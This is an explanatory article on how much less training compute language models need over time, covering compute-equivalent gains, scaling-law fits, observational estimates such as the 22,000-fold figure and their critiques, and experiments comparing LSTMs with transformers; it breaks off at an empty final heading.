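# Which innovations made language models cheaper to train

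## How savings in training compute are measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating this step. Developers train the model rather than writing its prediction rules by hand. They start with a neural network, which contains many numbers set to random values, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts those numbers, using many passages of text, to improve the predictions. This takes a very large amount of arithmetic.

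Since 2012, the training compute needed to reach a given level of quality has fallen by orders of magnitude. The transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, replaced the earlier recurrent networks. Researchers also changed the balance between network size and the amount of training text, divided networks into "experts" of which only a few work at a time, adopted better optimizers (the rules for adjusting a network's numbers during training), and made many smaller changes. How much each change contributed is less clear. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023 and tried to divide it among its sources. Any such division needs a common unit, and most work in this field uses the same one.

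### Parameters, tokens and FLOPs

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, and N stands for how many there are. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D stands for the number of tokens processed in training. The cost of training, C, is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOPs: single additions and multiplications. A simple formula links the three:

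C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter per token. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, or about four per parameter per token, which brings the total to about six.

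Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10²⁵, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

The formula is an approximation that omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the tokens of a passage to one another. This computation grows with the length of the passage. In the main training phase of Beam, a recent model, the omitted part was about 2% of the total, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For networks divided into experts, N must count only the parameters active for each token, since the others are not used to process it.

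### Loss and scaling laws

Model quality is usually measured by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training; lower is better. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

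No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor could not know which name a novelist will pick for a new character. The loss that would remain is called the irreducible loss, E. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text. Researchers do not observe E directly but infer it from how losses flatten out. The published values that Gundlach and colleagues collected range from 1.68 to 2.01, depending partly on the text.

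What remains above E shrinks in a regular way as compute grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity, and its simplest form is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, A sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. For small modern transformers, Gundlach and colleagues used E = 1.9 and fitted A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. Put 10¹⁶ FLOPs into that formula and the loss is about 4.70. At 10¹⁷ it is 4.16, and at 10¹⁸ it is 3.73. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the reducible part, the part above E. Halving the reducible part takes about 1,700 times more compute.

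Exponents differ between studies. Hoffmann and colleagues' fits imply an exponent of 0.154, but they used different text and a different way of cutting it into tokens. The way compute is counted also affects the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares several conventions, which differ in details such as whether to include the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and the fitted exponent ranges from 0.065 to 0.074. A comparison of two training methods is therefore reliable only when both use the same text, the same tokens and the same way of counting compute.

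### Compute-equivalent gain

If a new method lowers the loss by 0.05 with the same training compute, it is hard to tell from that number alone how large the improvement is. Researchers therefore estimate how much more compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss.

Researchers measure savings in training compute with the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Gundlach and colleagues apply it to training itself and define it as a function f. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with compute C/f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10²¹ FLOPs and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain at that budget is 10×. The gain is relative to the old method,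 called the reference algorithm, so it can be interpreted only when that algorithm is specified.

An estimate of compute savings is also meaningful only for a given measure of performance. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training on human instructions and preferences behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would. It gave no improvement on many other language tests. Loss on general text is less erratic, which is one reason most studies in this field rely on it.

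This way of measuring began in image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, as a fixed target. They found that by 2019 the most efficient network could reach it with 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used.

On a chart of loss against compute, with compute on the horizontal axis, an improvement moves the whole curve to the left because reaching any given loss takes less compute. If the compute axis is logarithmic, the horizontal distance between the old and new curves shows the gain. Epoch AI expresses this as "effective compute", which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain. Because the curves are so flat, small vertical differences correspond to large horizontal ones. With an exponent of 0.093, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 5% is equivalent to using about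 1.7× as much compute. Errors are magnified in the same way, so a slightly mistuned baseline can make a new method look much better than it is.

### Parallel shifts and steeper slopes

The gain is written as a function because it may differ from one budget to another. If the old and new curves share E and have exponents α(old) and α(new), setting their losses equal gives

f(C) = k · C^(1 − α(old)/α(new))

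with k a constant. When the exponents match, C drops out and the gain is the same everywhere. (On a chart of reducible loss, with both scales logarithmic, the two lines run parallel.) Such an innovation is scale-invariant. When the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gain keeps growing with the budget. That makes the innovation scale-dependent, although a changed exponent is not the only way for a gain to vary with scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, draw much the same line under the names "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent".

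The table uses invented numbers. Innovation A is scale-invariant. Innovation B raises the exponent from 0.07 to 0.10.

| Old method's compute | Compute needed with A | Gain from A | Compute needed with B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3× | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2× |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3× | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8× |
| 10²² FLOPs | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 3× | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 32× |

A researcher with only enough compute for the first row would pick A. B might even hurt performance at that size. When Sanderson and colleagues trained small models, the techniques they had classed as compute-dependent made the smallest models perform worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

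Nobody trains a 2012-style network with 2023-scale compute just for comparison, so the large gains in the bottom row of a real table are extrapolated from curves fitted to small runs. A small error in an exponent therefore changes those gains a great deal. If B's gain in the first row stays at 2× but the old exponent is 0.075 instead of 0.07, the gain in the last row falls from 32× to 20×.

### Combining gains

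Gains from separate changes multiply if the changes do not interfere with each other. If one change cuts the compute needed to a half and another cuts what remains to a third, a sixth is left, which is a total gain of 6×. Often the changes do interfere. Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements they tested gave a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains.

Dividing a total saving among innovations is awkward because their gains multiply, so each one's share depends on the order in which they arrived. Suppose a 100× gain and a 10× gain together cut the compute needed for a task from 1,000 units to 1. If the 100× gain came first, it cut compute from 1,000 units to 10, which is about 99% of the total saving. If it came second, it cut compute from 100 units to 1, which is about 10%.

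Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition. An innovation's log share is the logarithm of its own gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. If one innovation gives a 100× gain and another gives 10×, the total is 1,000×. The base-10 logarithms of these numbers are 2, 1 and 3, so the shares are 67% and 33% in either order. Log shares are not shares of money saved, and they can make small improvements look large, since a doubling gets 10% of a 1,000× total.

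Log shares also depend on scale when the gains do. Suppose a model used both innovations from the table and their gains multiplied. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the total gain would be 6×, and B's share would be 39%. At 10²² FLOPs, the total would be 96×, and B's share would be 76%. A percentage for the transformer, or for any other innovation whose gain grows with the compute budget, therefore has to be reported with the budget it applies to.

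### What a FLOP count leaves out

The price of training a model can fall much faster than the compute it requires. Hernandez and Brown give figures for both, using a later image-recognition target, the accuracy of a network named ResNet-50. Better algorithms cut the FLOPs needed by a factor of 10 over about four years, while entrants in a public contest cut the price 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than one year. The price also reflected better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. Counting FLOPs excludes these factors, so it is a better way to measure progress in algorithms.

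Training runs with the same FLOP count can take different amounts of time. During steady operation, the chips that trained Beam did 21% of the arithmetic they were theoretically capable of, and the same run on chips kept twice as busy would have taken half as long. Some well-known innovations, such as FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out the attention calculation, save hours and energy without reducing the number of operations in the formula. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of one project. By the 6ND formula, the first and longest stage of training its 32-billion-parameter model, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 10²⁴ FLOPs. The whole project, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour.

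Saving memory is different from saving compute. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, sets FLOPs per token and peak memory as separate targets. Its FLOP count excludes the optimizer's arithmetic.

Large training runs can go wrong partway, and an innovation that prevents this may be worth far more than its measured savings in compute. Gundlach and colleagues say that a type of normalization (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range) and the schedules that set the size of each adjustment save only a modest number of FLOPs but make training markedly more reliable. Meta's engineers openly traded compute savings for stability with Llama 3. They chose a dense design, in which every parameter works on every token, over the divided networks of mixture-of-experts to keep training as stable as possible.

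A smaller model costs less to run, which matters when it serves perhaps millions of users, so developers train small models far longer than the training budget alone would justify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that, for a fixed amount of training compute, the lowest loss comes at about 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest Qwen3 model listed in *UberWeb* (2026) has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. A larger model could have reached the same loss with much less training compute, but it would have cost more to run.

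## Estimating the shares from the record of published models

Researchers can measure savings in compute by training old and new kinds of model side by side, or by looking for a trend in results that others have already published. The second method is cheaper and covers much larger models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses it and is the source of the 22,000× figure. Some of the paper's numbers differ a good deal between the preprint and the final conference version.

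### A scaling law with a date in it

The team gathered more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers. For each, they needed the number of parameters, the size of the training text, the publication date and a score on one of three standard test sets: Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all four. Each score is a perplexity, and its logarithm is the loss.

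The starting point was a scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues that treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the error that comes from a network of limited size, and the third is the error that comes from limited text. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

N(eff) = N · e^(g·t)  and  D(eff) = D · e^(h·t)

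Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If h is 0.9, a model published a year later learns as much from a text as the earlier model would from one 2.5 times as long. Fitting the formula to the collected models gives values for g, h and the other constants. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. In the first version g was about 0.06 and h about 0.90, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.6 a year, halving every nine months or a little less.

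The team tried about 90 variants of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the others predicted it. The data were too noisy to estimate E reliably, so the main formula sets it to zero; a variant that included it gave a similar halving time. The split between g and h is also unreliable, though their sum is reasonably stable.

| Version | Halving time, main formula | Halving time, several formulas pooled |
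|---|---|---|
| First (95% intervals) | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) |
| Final (90% intervals) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

Both abstracts give a rounded result of 8 months, but the interval is 5 to 14 months in the first version and 2 to 22 in the final one. Between the versions, the team rechecked the data, corrected errors and changed the pooling. The first version combined the ten best-fitting variants, while the final one combines different structures of the formula, which better reflects the doubt about which structure is right.

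Ho and colleagues calculated the total of about 22,000× by applying a halving time of 7.5 months to the nine years from 2014 to 2023. They started in 2014 because their earliest model with known training compute dates from that year, although later papers often give the span as 2012 to 2023. The total is extremely sensitive to the halving time. It would be more than 200,000× at 6.1 months and only 28× at 22.5 months.

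No pair of models in the data shows a saving of even 10,000×, let alone 22,000×. As a more direct check, the team also looked for later models that matched an older one with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, those rates would give savings of about 600× and 90×. The check uses only a handful of models, but it is a reason to treat 22,000× as a rough extrapolation.

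### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Over the same nine years, the compute developers used for training grew about a million-fold. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of this growth came from using more compute and 42% from using it more efficiently.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among the factors that produced it. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the contribution each one makes when added. In the earlier example of a 100× gain and a 10× gain, the larger one accounts for 99% of the reduction if it comes first and 10% if it comes second. Its Shapley share is the average, about 55%, whereas its log share is 67%.

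In the study, the result to divide was the fall in predicted perplexity between an older and a newer model. The factors were larger models, more data, and more efficient use of each. The final version gives these shares, leaving out the efficiency of parameters because its share was almost always zero:

| Comparison | Larger model | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 17% | 40% | 44% |
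| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| 2016 LSTM to 2018 transformer | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the type of recurrent network that dominated before the transformer. According to the study, 60–95% of the improvement came from scaling up and 5–40% from algorithms.

The 18% in the third row is what two years of smooth, average progress would contribute. It does not measure the transformer's contribution, because the main formula includes each model's date but nothing about its design. The figure would be the same if the 2018 model had been another LSTM of the same size.

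### What the transformer and Chinchilla were worth

To estimate the transformer's contribution, the team added a term that multiplies the loss of every transformer by a constant below 1. The data contained 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. In the first version, transformers had 4.6% less reducible loss than other models with the same size, training data and date. Because loss falls slowly with compute, that difference is equivalent to 7.2× as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. The log share is log(7)/log(20,000), or about 20%. In the final version, transformers had 5.4% less reducible loss, which is equivalent to 9.6× as much compute and gives a share of 23%.

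Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60× gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers, but that is not Ho and colleagues' own estimate. The number probably comes from a sentence in which they cite Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 61× less compute. That comparison was between two complete English-to-French translation systems, so it also includes other improvements made in those three years. The error raises the transformer's share of the logarithmic total from 20–23% to 41%. It also makes two kinds of evidence appear to agree. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their own experiments to a gain of about 77× at 2017 compute levels, which is close to 60× but eight times Ho and colleagues' actual estimate.

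Ho and colleagues calculated their figure for Chinchilla instead of estimating it from the record of models. Hoffmann and colleagues had used the Chinchilla model to show that developers were making networks too large for the amount of text they used. Ho and colleagues worked out the best loss under the old and new rules for dividing compute between model size and data, then calculated how much compute the new rule would save. The first version of their paper gives savings of 1.75× at the scale of GPT-2 and 4× at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. Epoch AI, where several of the team worked, summarized this as 8 to 16 months of progress, or one to two halvings. The final version gives savings of only 1.25× to 1.6×. At a halving time of 7.5 months, that is about two and a half to five months of progress, so the widely quoted 8 to 16 months is out of date.

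### Three objections

The formula assumes that every developer's methods are equally good in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption is hard to believe and can distort the result. Developers know something about the quality of their own methods, for instance from small test runs, and they take this into account when choosing how much compute and data to use.

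If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the regression includes only the data. It therefore overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress in methods. The errors are reversed if developers with good methods collect less data because they can win with less. Whitfill proves that, under mild assumptions, the bias in the estimate of progress in methods always has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and unobserved quality. Both cases are plausible, so the sign of the bias in practice is an open question.

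The error could be large. Whitfill ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues, with the true rate of progress set to 45% a year. The method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' study overstates progress. Controlled experiments, in which the method stays fixed, put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while the study's estimate was about 0.04. The rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the study overstates the rate by a factor of about nine. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about an order of magnitude. Because the factor applies to the growth rate, it would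 cut 22,000× to its ninth root, about 3×, rather than to about 2,000×, as their description might suggest.

That is almost certainly too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9× from the transformer and later changes even in very small models. The two exponents may also differ simply because about 80% of the models with known compute fall in a range where, according to Ho and colleagues, their data can hardly distinguish a steep scaling law from a shallow one. Whatever the cause, if the exponent is badly estimated, so is the rate of progress.

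Another objection is that the main formula gives an innovation the same value at every compute budget, although budgets grew over time. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1× a year in the compute of notable models. At that rate, compute grows a hundredfold in a little over three years, which would raise the gain from the previous section's hypothetical innovation B from 2× to 8×. Even if nobody invented anything in those years, a formula that includes only the date would show methods improving by about 50% a year.

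Ho and colleagues warned that their total might not apply to small models, and they tested formulas in which the exponents could change. They concluded that changing exponents had contributed little and that their main formula predicted better. In the final version of the paper, however, a formula with separate exponents for transformers and other models had a prediction error of 0.0438 at its best setting, against 0.0468 for the main formula. The difference is small and does not establish that the transformer's gain grows with scale, but the data do not rule that out.

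### Several times a year

One of the study's authors, in a later review for Epoch AI, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The review nevertheless defends the view that the compute needed for a given capability falls "several times per year", because different methods and datasets lead to rates of that size. One is a 2025 estimate by Whitfill himself with Snodin and Becker. Several others come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability. The review lists these yearly rates:

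| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| The same, simpler regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| The same, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The review's own best guess is a gain of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. In its single example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

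The agreement among the table's five rows gives the estimates some support, but less than it might seem to. All of the estimates are observational, so unmeasured differences between developers can affect them all. None can properly separate the effects of time and scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that it has too little data on starting models of different sizes to test whether gains depend on scale. The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured loss after the main training run, while the later studies measured benchmark scores, which further training can raise.

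The highest rates come from the most recent models. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) covers 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60× a year, and the median gives 16×. Scher's overall expectation for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

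As the word "catch-up" in the title indicates, the analysis measures how quickly developers can match what an earlier model has already done, and the earlier model can help them do it. In a technique called distillation, developers train a small model on a large model's outputs, and the compute count for the small model usually omits the compute used to train the large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. Newer models also benefit from better data and from training aimed at the kinds of questions on the tests. Many of them make up for less training compute by using more compute to reason at length before answering.

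The method is also unreliable when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimate. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to more than 200 million times a year. Scher's 16× is more believable than the 60× because such cases affect a median less, but neither figure measures how fast people discover better algorithms.

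### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally good. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

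The log-odds of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), and using it keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. The period effect measures improvement shared by all developers, the developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent change in compute as a power of ten. The period effect for mid-2024 to early 2025, the last period, is 0.69 relative to the first, late 2022 to autumn 2023. The gain from shared progress is therefore 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5×.

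The effect for the middle period was already 0.70, so on these figures shared progress made one jump around the end of 2023 and then stopped. Spreading the 7.5× evenly between the midpoints of those periods gives about 3.5× a year. This is in line with the other estimates, but it is not very reliable because it assumes steady progress.

Differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3× as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60×. Within a single company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. These gaps are strong evidence that the methods used in a given year were not all equal. The developer effect also includes carefully chosen data and learning from larger models, so Microsoft's figure does not show that its algorithm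 was 60 times better than a small developer's.

Compute mattered most for the most capable models. The study attributes to compute 77% of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of that of the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer advantage 0.3, while the change in the model-specific remainder subtracted 1.3. Most of that change comes from Llama 2 70B, which scored about 0.9 better than expected from the fitted equation, given its compute, date and developer. GPT-4.5 scored about 0.5 worse than expected.

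GPT-4.5's shortfall may come from a bad estimate of its training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, and Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the later Grok 4. If the true number were a tenth of that, the contribution of compute would fall to about +2.1 and the change in the remainder would shrink to about −0.5. Compute would still account for most of the improvement. Compute also remained the main factor when the team excluded all models with compute figures from that source.

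Among smaller models, the least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developer advantages contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold. The finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance therefore applies to the best models of their time, and is of little use for estimating how much less compute it later took to match an older model.

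### Why these regressions cannot name an innovation

A period effect combines the effects of everything that changed between two dates. If most developers adopt a new optimizer, a new normalization step and better-filtered text in the same year, the regression estimates a single effect for all three. Separating them would require data on which models used each change, and enough models of similar size and date that lacked it. Successful innovations spread quickly, so developers soon stop releasing models without them.

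The transformer's share is the easiest to estimate, because the data of Ho and colleagues contain many models with and without it. Even so, other changes came at about the same time. Around the time of the first GPT models, developers began to split text into pieces of words instead of whole words, which can cut the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged LSTM by about 30%. At the study's estimated pace of 10% a year, that equals more than three years of progress. Models also began to process longer passages at once. By a rough calculation in the study, this lowered loss each year by 10–60% as much as all algorithmic progress did. When the team excluded transformers from the data, too few models remained for a usable estimate of progress.

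Ho and colleagues themselves recommend experiments for measuring the value of particular innovations. An experimenter can train two models that differ in one respect, using the same text, test and budget, though usually with far less compute than the published models used.

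## The move from recurrent networks to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and small transformers on the same text to measure how much compute the transformer saved. The saving grew with the training budget. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimated that an LSTM would need several hundred times as much compute as a transformer to perform equally well.

### How an LSTM reads text

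A recurrent network reads one token at a time. After each token it updates a list of numbers called the state, and it predicts the next token from the state alone. If h is the state and x is the current token, the update has the form

h(new) = f(h(old), x)

In an LSTM, the main part of the state is the cell, c. In one common version it changes by the rule

c(new) = g · c(old) + (1 − g) · z

Here z is a candidate value that the network calculates from the current token and the old state. Each number in the cell has its own forget gate g, which lies between 0 and 1. The old number stays almost unchanged when g is close to 1, and the candidate replaces it when g is close to 0.

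A recurrent network's state has a fixed size. The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained carries 768 numbers forward, whether it has read ten tokens or ten thousand. If a character's name appears once and matters again 500 tokens later, the state has to retain it through 500 updates while storing everything else worth keeping in the same 768 numbers.

In practice, LSTMs use mostly recent text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested trained LSTMs on shortened contexts. Keeping only the last 150 tokens on Penn Treebank, or the last 250 on Wikipedia articles, raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 1%.

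### How attention helps

A transformer keeps separate information for every token instead of compressing the text into one state. In each layer, it calculates three lists of numbers per token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it. Each comparison gives a score. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. It can therefore use information about a name from 500 tokens earlier in one step, without that information having been overwritten by later updates.

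The drawback is that the stored keys and values grow with the length of the passage, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but were less accurate on later tokens. Larger transformers also gained more than smaller ones from each additional stretch of text.

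This suggests why attention should help more as models grow. A small network mostly learns short-range patterns, such as which words tend to follow each other, and a small state is enough for those. A larger network has already learned them, so more of its remaining errors depend on distant text. The LSTM's state also grows more slowly than its parameter count. A layer u units wide has about 8u² parameters but carries only 2u numbers forward, so quadrupling the parameters only doubles the state.

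Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, well within the range LSTMs can use, and the transformers still outperformed them.

### Fewer operations and faster hardware

Attention also makes better use of training hardware, an advantage that a FLOP count does not measure. An LSTM cannot process token 100 until it has finished token 99. A transformer can process all the tokens in a training passage at the same time, because the whole passage is already known. Training chips perform many thousands of operations at once, and an ordinary LSTM leaves much of that capacity idle.

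*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) treats the updates for a whole passage as one system of equations. The program starts with a rough guess for every state, then corrects all the states together, and three rounds of correction were enough. The number of successive steps in each round grows with the logarithm of the passage length, so 2,048 tokens take about 11 steps per round, or 33 in total, instead of 2,048.

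The method ran up to 665 times faster than processing the tokens in order, although it used somewhat more FLOPs. To keep the extra computation manageable, the team had to simplify the LSTM so that each number in its state depends on fewer numbers from the previous state.

Gundlach and colleagues report savings in FLOPs, so their figures exclude this speedup. The speedup may have mattered just as much to developers in 2017, because a network that takes years to train is useless even if it needs few FLOPs.

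### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained their networks on part of C4, a large collection of cleaned web text, using 40 training tokens per parameter. They compared one-layer LSTMs with two versions of the transformer. The "modern" version has components that were standard by 2023, and the "retro" version undoes four of the changes made since 2017. The transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from about 1.6 million to 20.5 million.

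The most important setting to tune was the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. For each type of network, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs on 5% of the recommended amount of text. They then fitted a formula that gives the best learning rate for any size.

The team based the LSTM on a strong recipe from 2017. Their only change was to remove dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. Dropout was harmful when web text was plentiful. In a test at one size, removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size.

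For each type of network, they took the lowest loss reached at each budget from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upward, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law, A·C^(−α):

| Network | A | Exponent α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 | 0.980 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 0.999 |

R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted curve, and 1 is a perfect fit. Most of the difference in exponents is between the LSTM and the retro transformer, so most of it came from the transformer's basic design rather than later refinements.

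The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77×, compared with the 7.2× that Ho and colleagues first estimated.

For 2023, the researchers use a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. At that budget, they estimate a 352× efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with a "Kaplan transformer", which is the retro transformer with compute divided between model size and data by the 2020 rule. They calculated this network's performance by adjusting the retro transformer's curve, without training the network itself.

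### Recalculating the 2023 gain

The published fits are enough to calculate the gain in 2023. The following arithmetic is not in the paper and uses the modern transformer.

Suppose a developer spends 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs on an LSTM. Its reducible loss is

39.7 × (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.067) ≈ 1.31

The transformer reaches the same loss when 86.2 × C^(−0.093) = 1.31, which gives C ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The recurrent network needs about 365 times as much compute.

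Now suppose the developer spends the 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs on the transformer instead, and ask what an LSTM would need to match it.

| Budget held at 1.3 × 10²² | Total loss reached | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM's | 3.21 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 365× |
| The transformer's | 2.66 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600× |

The compute-equivalent gain is usually defined with C as the old method's budget, which gives 365×. Setting C to the transformer's budget gives 3,600× from the same two curves, because the transformer reaches a lower loss with that budget and the gap between the curves widens as loss falls. The larger figure is relevant to how much more compute it would have taken to build a 2023 model as an LSTM.

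The match between 365× and the published 352× is probably a coincidence. The published figure appears to hold the transformer's budget fixed and to start from the retro curve. The fits give about 1,400× under those assumptions. Gundlach and colleagues put the penalty for the 2020 rule at 3.7×, and dividing by that gives about 380×. Rounding can explain the remaining difference from 352×.

The 365× and 3,600× figures are very sensitive to rounding in the published exponents. An exponent printed as 0.067 could be anything from 0.0665 to 0.0675, and the one printed as 0.093 could also be off by up to 0.0005. If A stays at its published value, the 365× could range from about 220× to 610×, and the 3,600× from about 1,600× to 8,200×. Even within the range of the experiment, the rounded fits give 6.8× and 25×, while the paper reports 7.9× and 29×.

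### How far to trust the extrapolation

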